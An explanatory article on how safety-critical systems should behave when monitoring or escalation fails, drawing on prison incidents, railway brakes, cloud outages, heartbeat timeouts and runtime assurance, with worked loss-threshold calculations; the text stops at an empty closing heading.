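# Fallback states of safety-critical systems when monitoring or escalation fails

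## What a fallback state is, and how monitoring and escalation fail

A fallback state is what a system does when the person or device that should be monitoring it, or the person it should ask for a decision, does not respond. A system here can be a machine, a computer program or an organisation whose staff follow rules, such as a train, a driverless car or a prison wing at night. Engineers have designed fallback states for machinery since the nineteenth century. The same problem arises wherever someone needs permission to act and may not get an answer.

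The Prisons and Probation Ombudsman investigates deaths in prisons in England and Wales. Its bulletin *Policy into Practice* (2025) describes an officer who was counting prisoners in a segregation unit at about 5:30 one morning when he saw part of a prisoner's face and thought its colour was odd. He radioed colleagues to come to the unit and said he thought the prisoner had tied something around his neck. He did not open the door. He said someone had told him that he had to call the night manager and wait. The door stayed shut for nearly five minutes after he reached the cell. The Ombudsman believes that staff who think a prisoner might be hanging should go in as soon as possible, after a quick assessment of the risk.

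In a similar, invented case from computing, a company uses a software agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, to tidy its file storage. The agent needs an administrator's approval before it deletes anything. At two in the morning, while the administrator is asleep, it sends a request to delete a folder of old backups. The agent could keep waiting, drop the task, continue with the steps that need no approval, or delete the folder. What it does depends on whether and how its programmers handled the case where no one replies.

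### Terms

A monitor, such as the officer on his round, is a person, device or program that watches a system, or a person in its care, and can raise an alarm or intervene. An escalation route is a way to pass a problem to someone with more authority, skill or means to act, such as the officer's call to the night manager or the agent's message to the administrator. The fallback state is what the system does when the monitor or the route fails, which for the officer was to stand at the door.

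A fallback state need not be a safe state. A safe state is a condition in which the risk of harm is acceptable and stays acceptable for as long as the system may have to remain there. For example, waiting for a manager outside a prisoner's locked door is safe enough for fifty minutes if the prisoner is asleep, but not for even one minute if the prisoner is hanging. arc42, a reference site for software architects, defines a safe state more loosely as the configuration that minimises harm when the system cannot determine the correct action. By that definition every system has a safe state, since some option is always the least harmful. Under the stricter definition there may be none, in which case the designer has to keep the system out of positions where it would need one. arc42 also includes a useful requirement that designers define the safe state separately for every component and every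 mode of operation.

A fallback state is different from redundancy, which means having a second monitor or escalation route, such as a deputy who takes the call when the night manager does not. Redundancy makes loss of contact rarer, but someone still has to decide what happens when the deputy does not answer either. The system can shut down, continue at reduced speed, hold its position, or rely on standing authority, which is permission given in advance to act in stated circumstances without asking.

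Ordinary error handling deals with faults in the task while supervision still works, as when a download breaks off and the agent tries again. The same mechanism can be error handling in one place and produce a fallback state in another. For example, programmers often place a "circuit breaker" between a program and a remote service, so that after a set number of failed calls the program stops calling and uses a preset answer. This is error handling if the service supplies exchange rates. But when the service checks whether an action is dangerous, the preset answer is a fallback state, and whoever chose it made a safety decision, perhaps without realizing it.

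### Origins in railways and computing

George Westinghouse's first air brake, which he put on a Pennsylvania Railroad locomotive in 1869, used air pressure to apply the brakes. A pump on the locomotive compressed the air, and a single pipe carried it down the train. Westinghouse noted in his patent of 5 March 1872, *Improvement in steam-power air-brakes and signals*, that a break anywhere in the pipe made it useless for braking from there to the rear of the train. This failure followed from making the arrival of air the signal to brake, and presumably nobody had decided that the cars behind a break should be left without brakes.

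His 1872 apparatus had redundancy and a fallback state. Two pipes ran the length of the train, and either could work the brakes. Each car also had its own reservoir of compressed air and a valve with a mechanical trip. If a coupling parted, a cord turned the valve. If a car left the rails, a stem hanging beneath it struck the ground or the track and released a catch. In both cases, the stored air flowed into the brake cylinder and stopped the car without help from the locomotive.

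Railways went on to adopt a design without cords or stems, in which a "triple valve" on each car sits between the pipe and the car's air reservoir. Full pressure in the pipe holds the brakes off. When the pressure drops, the valve lets air from the reservoir through to apply the brakes, so the whole train stops if air escapes or the cars separate. *#273 Westinghouse Automatic Air Brake*, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' landmark entry, singles out this safeguard. However, a driver who brakes repeatedly on a long descent can drain the reservoirs faster than the locomotive refills them, and the train then loses both its normal braking and its fallback.

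A steam locomotive carried a fireman as well as a driver, so a second person was in the cab if the driver collapsed. At the end of the nineteenth century, electric traction made the fireman unnecessary, leaving the driver alone in the cab. How It Works' *What is the dead man's handle?* describes the solution as a sprung knob on the controller that the driver had to keep pressed. If the driver's hand lifted for any reason, the current cut out and the brakes came on.

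A knob or pedal cannot distinguish an attentive driver from a heavy object. Mok (2024), in *System Analysis on Driver Monitoring System for Mainline Railway*, reports that some drivers found the pedal annoying and illegally overrode it, and that railways added a vigilance device to make up for the pedal's weaknesses. After 60 seconds without driver activity, a light flashes and a bell rings, and the driver has about five seconds to release the pedal and press it again before the train brakes automatically. At 125 mph, the train covers about 3.6 kilometres in that time, and Mok considers the delay far too long. The device is also not hard to disable. In 2013, two coal-train drivers in Australia's Hunter Valley disabled theirs and read a newspaper.

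Computer scientists reached a similar idea while working on how to keep information private. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles, including "fail-safe defaults", which they credited to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser. Under this principle, a system denies access by default and specifies the conditions for granting it, rather than allowing access by default and specifying whom to keep out. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that this makes mistakes easier to notice. An error in a mechanism that grants permission tends to shut out someone entitled to access, who soon complains, whereas an error in a mechanism that excludes people tends to let someone in, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

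The argument works well for files, but less well where refusal can itself injure someone and the complaint may come too late to help. Refusing entry is not enough even for a shop door. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with an emergency exit, which lets people inside leave in an emergency without letting outsiders in.

### Fallback states that nobody chose

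A system still does something when it loses contact, even if its designers never considered that case. For example, three programmers who never thought about silence could each write a different rule for the agent with the backups. The first has the agent delete the folder unless the answer is "no", and the second has it delete the folder only if the answer is "yes". These two programs behave identically while the administrator is at her desk and answering, so both pass a test in which somebody always replies. At two in the morning, when nobody answers, the first program deletes the backups and the second does not. The third programmer makes the agent wait indefinitely for an answer, and by breakfast every other job that needs the storage is stuck behind it.

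arc42 lists this among the common faults of fail-safe design: developers add a feature and forget to define what happens when it fails. Its proposed check is an audit of every component and mode, in which any path to an undefined state counts as a gap. It also warns of transitions that stop halfway, with one motor halted while another keeps running, which leaves a machine neither working nor safe.

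When a system depends on people, the fallback state that operates is the one they believe in, even if the written policy is different. *Management of Internal Security (Closed) PF* (2024), HM Prison and Probation Service's policy framework for closed prisons in England and Wales, sets a deliberate fallback for unlocking cells at night. Normally, the night orderly officer must give authority and at least two or three staff must be present. Where there is, or appears to be, immediate danger to life, one member of staff may unlock the door and go in alone, after trying to get a spoken response, weighing the risks and informing the control room. Staff who cannot tell a colleague what they are doing should set off an alarm, which serves as a second escalation route.

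The officer who waited nearly five minutes was not acting on the rule in the 2024 text. The Ombudsman gives no date for the incident, which may have happened before that text was issued. But the Ombudsman had repeatedly recommended that governors make sure night staff understand that preserving life comes first, so staff had misunderstood the rule before.

### Five ways of losing contact

The simplest failure is an escalation route that doesn't work. For example, a care worker presses the call button in a resident's room and nothing happens, because a builder cut the cable earlier that day. If people use a route only in emergencies, a fault can go unnoticed for months unless something, such as a regular test signal, reveals it.

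An overloaded escalation route still works, but it can't deal with a new alarm promptly. For example, during a county-wide storm, the one engineer on call for a chain of water-pumping stations might receive thirty alarms in ten minutes. If the next alarm reports a flood in a room with live electrical equipment, it waits behind a string of minor faults.

A monitor that appears to be working but does nothing is harder to spot. Suppose a program checks the temperature of a chemical store and sends an "all well" message every minute. If the part that reads the thermometer crashes, the part that sends the message can keep running for days. Real cases are not rare. Seven people died when a tram crashed at Croydon, in south London, in 2016. Mok, drawing on the official investigation, reports that the driver had lost consciousness while downward pressure remained on the controller, so the safety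 device had no release of pressure to detect. Human monitors can fail in the same way. The Prisons and Probation Ombudsman describes an officer who began a roll check at around 7:10 a.m. and believed that a prisoner was alive and standing in the middle of his cell. At about 8:15 staff found the prisoner hanging, his body cold and with clear signs of rigor mortis. The Ombudsman concluded that he was almost certainly already hanging during the check.

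Sometimes people read an alert but nobody acts on it. Suppose a vaccine refrigerator warms up overnight and sends an alert to a mailbox that six pharmacists share. All six read it before nine, and each assumes that another has called the engineer. The Ombudsman describes a real example. Paramedics arrived at a prison at 2:02 p.m. while staff were giving a prisoner CPR, and they took another 18 minutes to reach him. One reason was that the orderly officer did not know that finding escorts for the ambulance was part of the role, and believed the gate staff would do it. The other was that prisoners were moving around the site, and staff were unsure how to let an ambulance through.

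The last failure occurs when the person with the authority to act can be reached but will arrive too late, and the people already there lack that authority. It can occur even when every device works and everyone is trying to help. For example, a laboratory technician smells gas and telephones the safety manager, who answers but is forty minutes' drive away, while the colleague standing beside the valve has no permission to close it. The officer at the cell door was in the same position as that colleague, or believed he was.

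These failures are most dangerous when they happen together. A common-cause failure is one event that disables several safeguards, or that creates the danger and disables the safeguard at the same time. If two monitors each fail on one night in a hundred, for unrelated reasons, both will fail on one night in 10,000. If a power cut also disables both on one night in a thousand, they will be out together on about eleven nights in 10,000, with power cuts causing nearly all of these joint failures. A third monitor on the same supply would hardly change the figure, because the power cut would disable it too.

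In the other kind of failure, the emergency itself removes the safeguard, as can happen in prisons. When staff radio an emergency code, the control room calls an ambulance, and the dispatcher needs to know whether the prisoner is conscious and breathing. The Ombudsman finds that control-room staff often do not know and may try to transfer the call to the wing office, where nobody can answer because the wing staff are dealing with the emergency. The prison service's remedy is to require staff who radio the code to also say whether the person is conscious and breathing, so that nobody has to be free to answer that call.

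## Which default is safe: refusing, stopping, continuing or opening

### What the words mean

A system fails closed when it refuses an action because it cannot make a required check. It fails open when it lets the action go ahead unchecked. When no answer arrives, a backup-cleanup program that deletes only after a "yes" fails closed, and one that deletes unless the answer is "no" fails open. Both terms apply to a particular check on a particular action, so the same program can fail closed on deletions and fail open on file searches.

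A fail-operational system can keep performing its essential function after a fault, usually because a spare part takes over. Airliners need fail-operational flight controls because they cannot stop in mid-air for repairs. Failing open can look the same from outside because work continues, but it continues without the check that a fail-operational system would still be running on its spare. The designer must still choose whether the system refuses actions or lets them through if the spare also fails.

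Stopping is often riskier than refusing because it interrupts something already in motion, while a refusal leaves things as they were before the request. For example, a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may be in more danger than one that drives slowly to the next exit.

"Open" and "closed" also mean different things in different fields. A valve that fails closed shuts off the flow when it loses power. Engineers usually want this on a fuel line, but on a cooling line they want the valve to fail open. In an electric circuit, "open" means that no current flows. Programmers kept this sense when they borrowed the term "circuit breaker", so a software breaker, as arc42 describes it, is open when it has stopped forwarding requests. If the breaker's preset answer is "no", the program fails closed when the breaker is open.

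| Equipment | "Open" means | "Closed" means |
|---|---|---|
| Software check that has failed | The action goes ahead | The program refuses the action |
| Valve | Fluid flows | Flow stops |
| Electric circuit | Current stops | Current flows |
| Door | People can pass | People cannot pass |

Locksmiths call an electric lock "fail-safe" if it unlocks when the power goes out and "fail-secure" if it stays locked. The term "fail-safe" can mislead, because a fail-safe lock on a morphine cupboard would leave the cupboard unlocked during a power cut. "Unlocks on failure" and "stays locked on failure" are clearer terms.

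### The argument for always refusing

The case for failing closed everywhere is that refusing does little harm, while an unchecked action may do a lot. It depends on three premises: doing nothing is harmless, people can make up for a delay later, and outages are rare and no more likely when conditions are dangerous. If all three are true, a refused request only has to wait until someone repairs the check.

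*CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) applies similar reasoning to AI agents that work inside companies. For example, an agent may prepare a $75,000 payment but must not send the payment instruction until it has the approval required for that amount. Payments suit the argument well because a supplier can usually wait a day. When authority is absent or the sources conflict, the agent may also escalate the question, quarantine the result or carry out a narrower version of the action instead of refusing.

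Doing nothing is harmless only when nothing bad is already happening. The officer outside the cell did nothing for nearly five minutes, which would have been harmless only if the prisoner had been well. When a pipe broke on a train with Westinghouse's first brake, the brakes behind the break did nothing and those cars rolled on.

Doing nothing can be hard to define. Researchers met this problem when they wanted to penalise AI systems for side effects, meaning changes beyond the task, such as a robot knocking over a vase on its way across a room. An obvious baseline for measuring these changes was the world as it would have been if the system had taken no action. Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and colleagues argued in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) that a robot carrying a heavy box is not being passive if it suddenly stops acting. They suggested comparing the robot's behaviour with a policy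 already known to be safe, even if that policy does the job less well.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues described another difficulty in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (2018). In one of their simulations, a vase travels along a conveyor belt and will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so an intact vase counts as a side effect when measured against that baseline. This gives the agent a reason to put the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward. They fixed this by comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on, which removes the reason to put the vase back. But the robot holding the box may drop it if it does nothing from that moment on.

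An instruction such as "on loss of contact, take no action" is incomplete. For a crane with a load in the air, it could mean cutting power to the motor, holding the load where it is, or continuing at the last speed the operator set. The designer has to choose one of these, and the right choice depends on what the crane was doing when it lost contact.

Defenders of refusal can reasonably reply that the system should move to a safe state instead of freezing, so the robot should put the box down. But this gives up the original rule, because putting the box down is an action the robot has to take without the check. Defenders can also argue that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, so a designer should prefer refusal even when it leads to somewhat more harm. That is a reason to give extra weight to harm the system causes, but it is weaker in a prison, where the prisoner cannot get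 help because the staff locked him in.

Delay does little harm in a great deal of office work. If the agent does not delete the backups at two in the morning, it can delete them at nine. Delay is harmful when an action is useful only for a limited time, as with a dose of insulin or an evacuation order. Refused requests also tend to come back all at once. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for other organisations' websites, had a network failure on 18 November 2025. Cloudflare (2025) reported that its engineers repaired the main fault at about 14:30 UTC, but a backlog of people trying to log in then overloaded the customer dashboard until about 15:30. Urgent work should have a second approver, but this only reduces how often the fallback is used.

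The weakest premise is that outages are rare and unrelated to danger, because some outages disable the tools needed to notice and repair them. On 12 June 2025, a fault disrupted Google Cloud, which rents computing to other companies, and took down the page where Google announces faults. The first notice therefore appeared about an hour late, and some customers lost their own monitoring because they ran it on Google Cloud. These details come from Google's incident report, reposted in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) by Ventrata, whose own online orders and payments had problems that day.

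Failing closed can prolong an outage. According to *Code Orange* (2025), Cloudflare's repair plan after its outages, security systems stopped staff from reaching the tools they needed to fix the problem. In November, customers who were not already logged in to the dashboard also could not get in to change their settings, because the login page relied on a Cloudflare bot-detection product that had failed.

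The best argument for failing closed is that some outages are attacks. If a system lets everything through whenever its check is down, an intruder can get in by disabling the check. During Cloudflare's November outage, its engineers at first suspected an attack, partly because the company's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, happened to fail at the same time. Their suspicion was reasonable, though wrong, and nobody can count on knowing the cause of an outage in its first few minutes.

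Defenders can also argue that one rule for everything is easy to follow and audit. Designers who choose case by case will sometimes choose badly, and Saltzer and Schroeder warned that a wrongful permission may go unnoticed. However, people tire of refusals. According to arc42, one failure mode of fail-safe design is that operators lose trust in a system that trips on harmless disturbances and, after enough trips, override or disable the safeguard. A strict rule can then leave a system with no check at all, as happened with the drivers who overrode their pedals.

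### Comparing the two losses

A designer can choose between refusing and permitting by comparing the average loss from each. Let *p* be the chance that an unchecked action is harmful, *H* the harm if it is, and *D* the loss from refusing a harmless one. *H* and *D* have to be in the same units, such as money, injuries or points on an invented scale.

Letting the action go ahead costs *H* with probability *p*, so the average loss is *pH*. Refusing costs nothing if the action would have been harmful, and costs *D* if it would have been harmless, which has probability 1 − *p*. The average loss from refusing is therefore (1 − *p*)*D*. Refusing is better when

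*pH* > (1 − *p*)*D*.

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives *pH* > *D* − *pD*. Adding *pD* to both sides gives *p*(*H* + *D*) > *D*, and so the system should refuse when

*p* > *D* / (*H* + *D*).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of *H* to *D*. It is 50% when they are equal and 1% when the harm is 99 times the loss from withholding.

Suppose an agent is about to delete a database and cannot reach the administrator. Deleting the wrong database would destroy records that nobody can replace, so *H* is 1,000. Leaving an unwanted database in place until morning uses a little storage, so *D* is 1. The threshold is 1/1,001, so the agent should refuse unless fewer than about one request in a thousand is a mistake. If one in a hundred is a mistake, the expected loss is 1,000 from allowing a hundred requests and 99 from refusing them all.

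Now suppose an officer who cannot reach the night manager finds a prisoner who does not respond. Entering may do harm, for example if the prisoner is pretending and attacks him. Most such attacks would cause minor injuries, so let *H* be 10. Most unresponsive prisoners are asleep, but if one in ten is dying and a death counts as 10,000, the average loss from staying outside, *D*, is 1,000. The threshold is 1,000/1,010, or about 99%, so the officer should stay out only if he is almost certain that entering would do harm.

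Both sets of numbers are invented, and someone who has seen an officer badly hurt may think 10 is far too low. Raising *H* to 1,000 lowers the threshold to 50%, so the officer should still go in unless an attack is more likely than not. In the database case, *H* could be ten times smaller and the threshold would still be only about 1%. Rough estimates are often good enough because the thresholds in the two cases are so far apart.

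The chance of harm is sometimes easier to estimate than either loss, because a working check leaves a record of its decisions. If the administrator refused 3 of the agent's last 200 deletion requests, *p* is around 1.5%, well above the threshold. This estimate assumes that requests made during an outage resemble the earlier ones, which may not be true.

The rule also treats a small chance of disaster and a steady run of small losses as equal if they average the same, though many people would accept a higher average loss to avoid the disaster. It also ignores who bears each loss. The officer risks being attacked, while the prisoner is harmed by the delay, so an officer who puts his own safety first will stay outside far too often. This is one reason to settle the matter in a written rule.

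Finally, the rule compares only two options, and a designer may be able to add a better one by making the action reversible. The agent could move the database to a holding area and delete it after thirty days. If correcting a mistake then only requires moving the database back, *H* falls from 1,000 to perhaps 1, and the threshold rises from 0.1% to 50%.

### When the outage and the danger arrive together

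The choice depends on the value of *D* during an outage, but designers can easily make the mistake of estimating it from an average day. For example, a remote operator might have to approve each start of a pumping station's emergency pump. If the pump stays off during a flood, the loss is 1,000. On any other day it is 1. Floods happen on one day in a thousand, so the average loss is about 2. Starting the pump when there is no water damages it, so *H* is 20. Using the average loss as *D* gives a threshold of 2/22, or about 9%. If 15% of start requests are false alarms, this estimate implies that the station should refuse to start the pump without approval.

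But storms that flood the station also bring down its telephone line. Suppose half the days on which the line fails are flood days. The average loss from withholding a start when the line is down is then about 500, the threshold is 500/520, or about 96%, and the station should start the pump. The storm probably also makes a false alarm less likely, which lowers *p* and strengthens the case for starting. A designer who used the figure for all days would choose the wrong default, because the default operates only on days when the line fails.

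An attack has the opposite effect, because it raises *p*. Suppose a shop sends each card payment to a fraud-screening service. Accepting a fraudulent payment costs 100 and refusing an honest one costs 2, so the shop should refuse unscreened payments if more than about 2% are fraudulent. If 1% are normally fraudulent and the service breaks down by accident, the shop should accept payments without it. If thieves disabled the service and now make a third of the payments, the shop should refuse them all. Since the shop can't tell an accident from an attack, it might accept small payments and hold large ones, which limits *H*.

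Designers have to do these calculations separately for each action, even within one system. The agent that tidies storage should refuse to delete anything while it cannot reach the administrator, but it should still search files and send a message if the disk is nearly full. An agent that fails closed on every action could not report that its approval system is down. Similarly, a prison can let a lone officer open a cell to save a life, as the rules for closed prisons in England and Wales do, without letting that officer open the outer gate.

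### What the US rules for reactors require

Appendix A to Part 50 of the US nuclear regulations, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, sets minimum design requirements for water-cooled plants. Criterion 23 covers the protection system, which senses accident conditions and responds automatically. If this system fails, it must end up in a safe state or in another state that its designers have shown to be "acceptable on some other defined basis", which is more flexible than an absolute rule to shut down.

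The criterion applies when the system is disconnected, loses energy such as electric power or compressed air, or is exposed to conditions such as fire, steam or radiation. A reactor accident can itself cause many of these events, so the criterion doesn't depend on failures being unrelated to danger. It also doesn't prescribe shutdown or any other particular state. A designer may choose a different state but has to demonstrate that it is acceptable.

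The flexibility makes sense because Criterion 20 requires the protection system to start both the systems that control the nuclear reaction and other safety equipment. The chain reaction should stop when power is lost, but cooling must be fail-operational, because the fuel keeps producing heat after the reaction stops and would be dangerous if left uncooled. Criterion 17 therefore requires one power system on the site and another fed from the grid, each able to keep the core cooled if the other is not working. The grid supply must come through two physically independent circuits, one of which must be available within seconds of a loss of coolant.

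Other criteria address common causes of failure. Criterion 22 requires that natural events, maintenance and accident conditions not disable the protection system by affecting its duplicate channels, and it favours parts that work on different principles. However, regulators had not yet settled specific requirements for systematic failures that affect several duplicate parts at once, which the introduction to the appendix lists as an open matter.

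### What Google and Cloudflare changed

The fault at Google Cloud in June 2025 began in Service Control, part of the layer that checks whether each request to Google's services is authorised and within the customer's quota. According to the report that Ventrata reposted, engineers had added a new quota check on 29 May without proper error handling. On 12 June someone entered a policy change with blank fields. The change spread around the world within seconds, Service Control crashed repeatedly in every region, and customers' requests returned errors. Engineers disabled the faulty part within 40 minutes, but one large region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover.

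Service Control had in effect failed closed, though apparently nobody had decided that it should. Google promised to split the program into isolated parts that fail open, so that it can still serve requests when a check fails. This is clearly right for quotas, because a customer who exceeds their allowance for an hour only uses some extra computing power, whereas refusing everyone stops thousands of businesses. It could be wrong for authorisation, since one unchecked request might expose a hospital's records. Whether the change is a good one therefore depends on which checks fail open, which Google did not specify.

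During its outage in November, Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of its traffic software to a new one, and the two versions handled the same fault differently. Cloudflare scores each request to a customer's website by how likely it is to come from a bot, using a regularly updated file of traits to look for. After a database change, this file doubled in size and exceeded a limit of 200 traits, when about 60 was normal. The new version crashed and returned error pages, while the old version kept running but gave every request a score of zero.

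Customers who ignored the scores noticed nothing when the score was zero, but those who had set their sites to block bots turned away large numbers of real visitors. The old software had let the traffic through, and the customers' own rules then refused it. Failing open at one step achieves little if the default value it passes on causes a refusal at the next. In *Code Orange*, Cloudflare concluded that its network should have let the traffic pass with "a passable classification".

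The same fault also hit Access, Cloudflare's product for controlling who may log in to a company's internal applications. Most people who tried to log in got an error page, and Cloudflare noted that no one whose login failed reached the application. People who had already logged in could carry on. Cloudflare's list of repairs did not include letting people in without a login. The decision rule supports that choice, because a stranger inside a company's payroll system could do much more harm than a missed bot usually does to a website.

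A second outage, on 5 December 2025, lasted about 25 minutes and affected about 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare handles. While strengthening protection against a newly disclosed weakness in React, a widely used tool for building websites, engineers switched off an internal testing tool, which exposed an old programming error. Cloudflare (2025) called its existing logic for refusing traffic "incorrectly applied" and promised to replace it in all critical components that handle customer traffic. Under the new logic, software that finds a corrupt configuration file should record the error and then either return to a known good state or pass the traffic without scoring it. Some services will probably let customers choose between failing open and failing closed, which is sensible because the same missed attack would cause very different losses for a bank and a local newspaper.

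Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) treats the choice of default as a trade-off between security and reliability. If Cloudflare's firewall had passed traffic uninspected during the 25-minute outage, the websites would have stayed up, but some might have been open to attacks on the weakness the engineers were trying to guard against.

This evidence is biased because Google and Cloudflare each wrote their reports just after an outage in which millions of people saw error pages, so the harm from refusing was recent and easy to measure. A company whose check fails open may never learn who got through. The reports are good evidence that these firms had been refusing traffic where they never meant to, but weaker evidence about how often failing open does harm. AI services have also been affected. Google Cloud (2026) reported that in February 2026 a fault in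 the safety-filtering service for its Gemini models gave customers errors for almost two hours, though Google did not state whether it had designed the service to refuse.

By May 2026, Cloudflare had decided that software unable to read a new configuration should keep using the last version that worked, which the company calls "fail stale". If there is no such version, the software fails open or closed, depending on a case-by-case review of whether reduced service is better than none. Cloudflare chose to fail open for bot scoring.

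Using the last good version postpones the choice, because the check can still run on older information. For bot scores, a file a few hours old is probably almost as good as a new one. An old list of cancelled staff passes is much less reliable, because it may omit a pass that security cancelled this morning, and it gets worse the longer the outage lasts.

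## Detecting lost contact and deciding how long to wait

A system enters its fallback state only after it detects that it has lost contact. Detection is hard because a failed monitor usually cannot report its own failure. For example, a cut cable cannot transmit an alarm, and a guard who has fainted cannot radio for help. The system therefore has to treat silence as a sign of lost contact, which is possible only if messages are due at known times.

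### Heartbeats, watchdogs and supervised lines

A heartbeat is a signal that a device sends at fixed intervals, so its absence shows that the device or the link has failed. For example, a remote operator's console might send one to a vehicle ten times a second. The vehicle restarts a timer each time a heartbeat arrives. If the timer reaches a set limit, called the timeout, the vehicle treats the silence as a failure and enters its fallback state. With a timeout of 0.3 seconds, this happens when three heartbeats in a row are missed.

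The vehicle should send heartbeats back to the operator, because a radio link can fail in only one direction, and the operator could otherwise keep steering a vehicle that no longer receives the commands. Each heartbeat should also carry a new number, so that the vehicle doesn't mistake a faulty relay repeating an old message for a working console.

A watchdog timer applies the same idea inside a single computer. A separate circuit counts down, and the program has to reset it regularly. If the program hangs, the count reaches zero and the circuit restarts the computer or cuts the power to whatever it controls. Whether the watchdog catches a fault depends on where the programmer puts the reset. For example, if the program in the chemical store had sent its "all well" message only after a fresh and plausible temperature reading, the crash would have stopped the messages. Some watchdogs also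 trip if the reset comes too early, since a program stuck in a loop may send resets very fast.

Alarm installers use a supervised line to detect a cut cable. In the simplest call-button circuit, no current flows until someone presses the button, so a cut cable looks the same as an unpressed button. In a supervised line, the installer fits a resistor at the far end and the control panel constantly applies a small voltage. With 10 volts and a 5,000-ohm resistor, 2 milliamps normally flow. If pressing the button connects an equal resistor in parallel, the current doubles to 4 milliamps and the panel raises the alarm. A cut reduces the current to zero and a short circuit raises it far above 4 milliamps, and the panel reports either as a fault. This tests only the wiring, so it would not detect that nobody is answering a prisoner's cell bell.

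### False alarms against delay

A timeout has to be long enough to ignore harmless gaps and short enough to leave time to act. Suppose the vehicle's radio link loses 1% of heartbeats, each independently of the others. The chance that three particular heartbeats in a row go missing is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. The console sends 864,000 heartbeats a day and a run of misses could begin at any of them, so a vehicle that stops after three misses will stop needlessly about 0.9 times a day. Waiting for a fourth miss takes another tenth of a second and lowers the chance to one in 100 million, which reduces needless stops to about one every 116 days.

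That may still be too many for a large fleet. A company running 1,000 such vehicles around the clock would have nearly nine false stops a day with the four-miss rule.

Radio links also usually lose messages in bursts. When a lorry passes between the vehicle and the antenna, every heartbeat is lost until it has passed. Suppose the link still loses 1% of heartbeats on average, but after each loss there is an 80% chance that the next one is lost too. The 8,640 losses a day then come in 1,728 bursts, with an average length of five heartbeats. About 64% of the bursts (0.8 × 0.8) last for at least three heartbeats, and each of these stops the vehicle.

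| Misses before the vehicle stops | Silence | False stops if losses are independent | False stops if losses come in bursts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 s | 0.9 a day | about 1,100 a day |
| 4 | 0.4 s | one in 116 days | about 880 a day |
| 35 | 3.5 s | practically none | 0.9 a day |

Waiting for a fourth miss now removes only a fifth of the false stops, and the vehicle has to wait 3.5 seconds to get back to 0.9 false stops a day. The average loss is 1% in both cases, so the useful measurement is how long the gaps last in the places and weather where the vehicle will run.

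Besides waiting longer, designers can add a second link through a different phone company, which helps if the two networks do not lose signal in the same places. The vehicle can also respond in stages, easing off the accelerator after 0.3 seconds without contact and stopping only after 3.5 seconds. A false alarm then usually slows the vehicle only briefly, so the first stage can use a short timeout.

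### The time budget

How long a system can afford to wait depends on how quickly harm follows a fault. In functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with control systems whose failure could hurt someone, designers require that

detection time + reaction time < time from fault to harm.

Car engineers call the time between a fault and the hazard it would cause the fault-tolerant time interval. Detection and reaction must both fit within it. The reaction time runs from detection until the system reaches a safe state, so it includes the time the fallback takes to work. For example, if a chemical tank would overheat dangerously 60 seconds after its cooling pump fails, and the emergency cooling takes 20 seconds to work, the system has less than 40 seconds to detect the failure.

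For a moving vehicle, the timeout is easier to calculate from distances than from times, because braking also delays the collision. Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) when it loses contact with the operator who is steering it. If it waits 0.3 seconds for a signal before braking, it covers 15 × 0.3 = 4.5 metres in that time. It then brakes at 5 m/s². The braking distance from speed *v* at deceleration *a* is *v*²/2*a*, or 225/10 = 22.5 metres, so the vehicle needs 27 metres in all. If the road is clear for 30 metres, it stops with 3 metres to spare. The longest timeout that still lets it stop within 30 metres is (30 − 22.5)/15 = 0.5 seconds.

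A link that loses heartbeats in bursts does not fit this budget. With a timeout of 3.5 seconds, the vehicle would need 52.5 + 22.5 = 75 metres to stop. To stop within 30 metres, it could travel at only about 7 m/s, or 25 km/h. The designer can therefore accommodate a poor link by lowering the speed. On a wet road where the brakes manage only 2.5 m/s², the braking distance at 15 m/s is 45 metres, which exceeds the 30-metre limit however short the timeout is.

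The same time budget applies when a person has to react. A driverless car can have a perfect connection to a remote-assistance centre and still wait too long because the staff are busy with other cars.

### Switching while recovery is still possible

A system may also need a fallback because the program controlling it is unreliable, particularly if that program is too complex for anyone to prove it always behaves safely. Runtime assurance means checking such a program while it runs and replacing it with something simpler before it causes harm. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s. A capable but unproven main controller, such as a neural network that drives a car, normally operates the system. A decision module monitors the system and, when necessary, switches to a backup controller simple enough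 for engineers to verify, such as one that brakes in a straight line.

The decision module relies on the set of recoverable states, which are the states from which the backup can still keep the system safe. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the state consists of its speed *v* and its distance *d* from the obstacle. If the backup brakes at 5 m/s², the car can recover as long as

*d* ≥ *v*²/10.

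At 15 m/s, the car needs 22.5 metres to stop. At 20 metres from an obstacle, it may still seem to be driving normally, but it will hit the obstacle at 5 m/s even if the backup takes over immediately.

Switching at exactly 22.5 metres would be risky too, because the decision module checks the car only at intervals. Suppose it checks ten times a second, and the main controller could accelerate the car at 3 m/s² between checks. By the next check, the car could have travelled another 1.5 metres and reached 15.3 m/s, from which it needs 23.4 metres to stop. The decision module therefore has to switch if the distance is below about 24.9 metres. In general, the main controller may keep control only if every state it could reach before the next check is still recoverable.

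This arrangement lets engineers replace the main controller without repeating the proof, since the proof covers only the backup and the decision module. But the proof holds only if its assumptions about the world are true. On ice that limits braking to 2 m/s², the car needs 56 metres to stop, and a decision module that assumes a dry road will switch far too late. If the main controller and the decision module rely on the same camera and it misses an obstacle, both fail. Adding a large margin makes the car brake unnecessarily more often, and choosing a timeout involves the same trade-off.

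The same scheme applies to lost contact. When a vehicle that depends on a remote operator loses contact, nobody controls it until its timeout expires. It must also leave room for the distance it travels in that time, which is why it needed 27 metres rather than 22.5. The set of recoverable states can also shrink while a system waits. For example, a drone that flies home when it loses its link has to turn back while it still has enough charge to get there, even if the link might return in another minute.

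### Emergency calls on the Optus network

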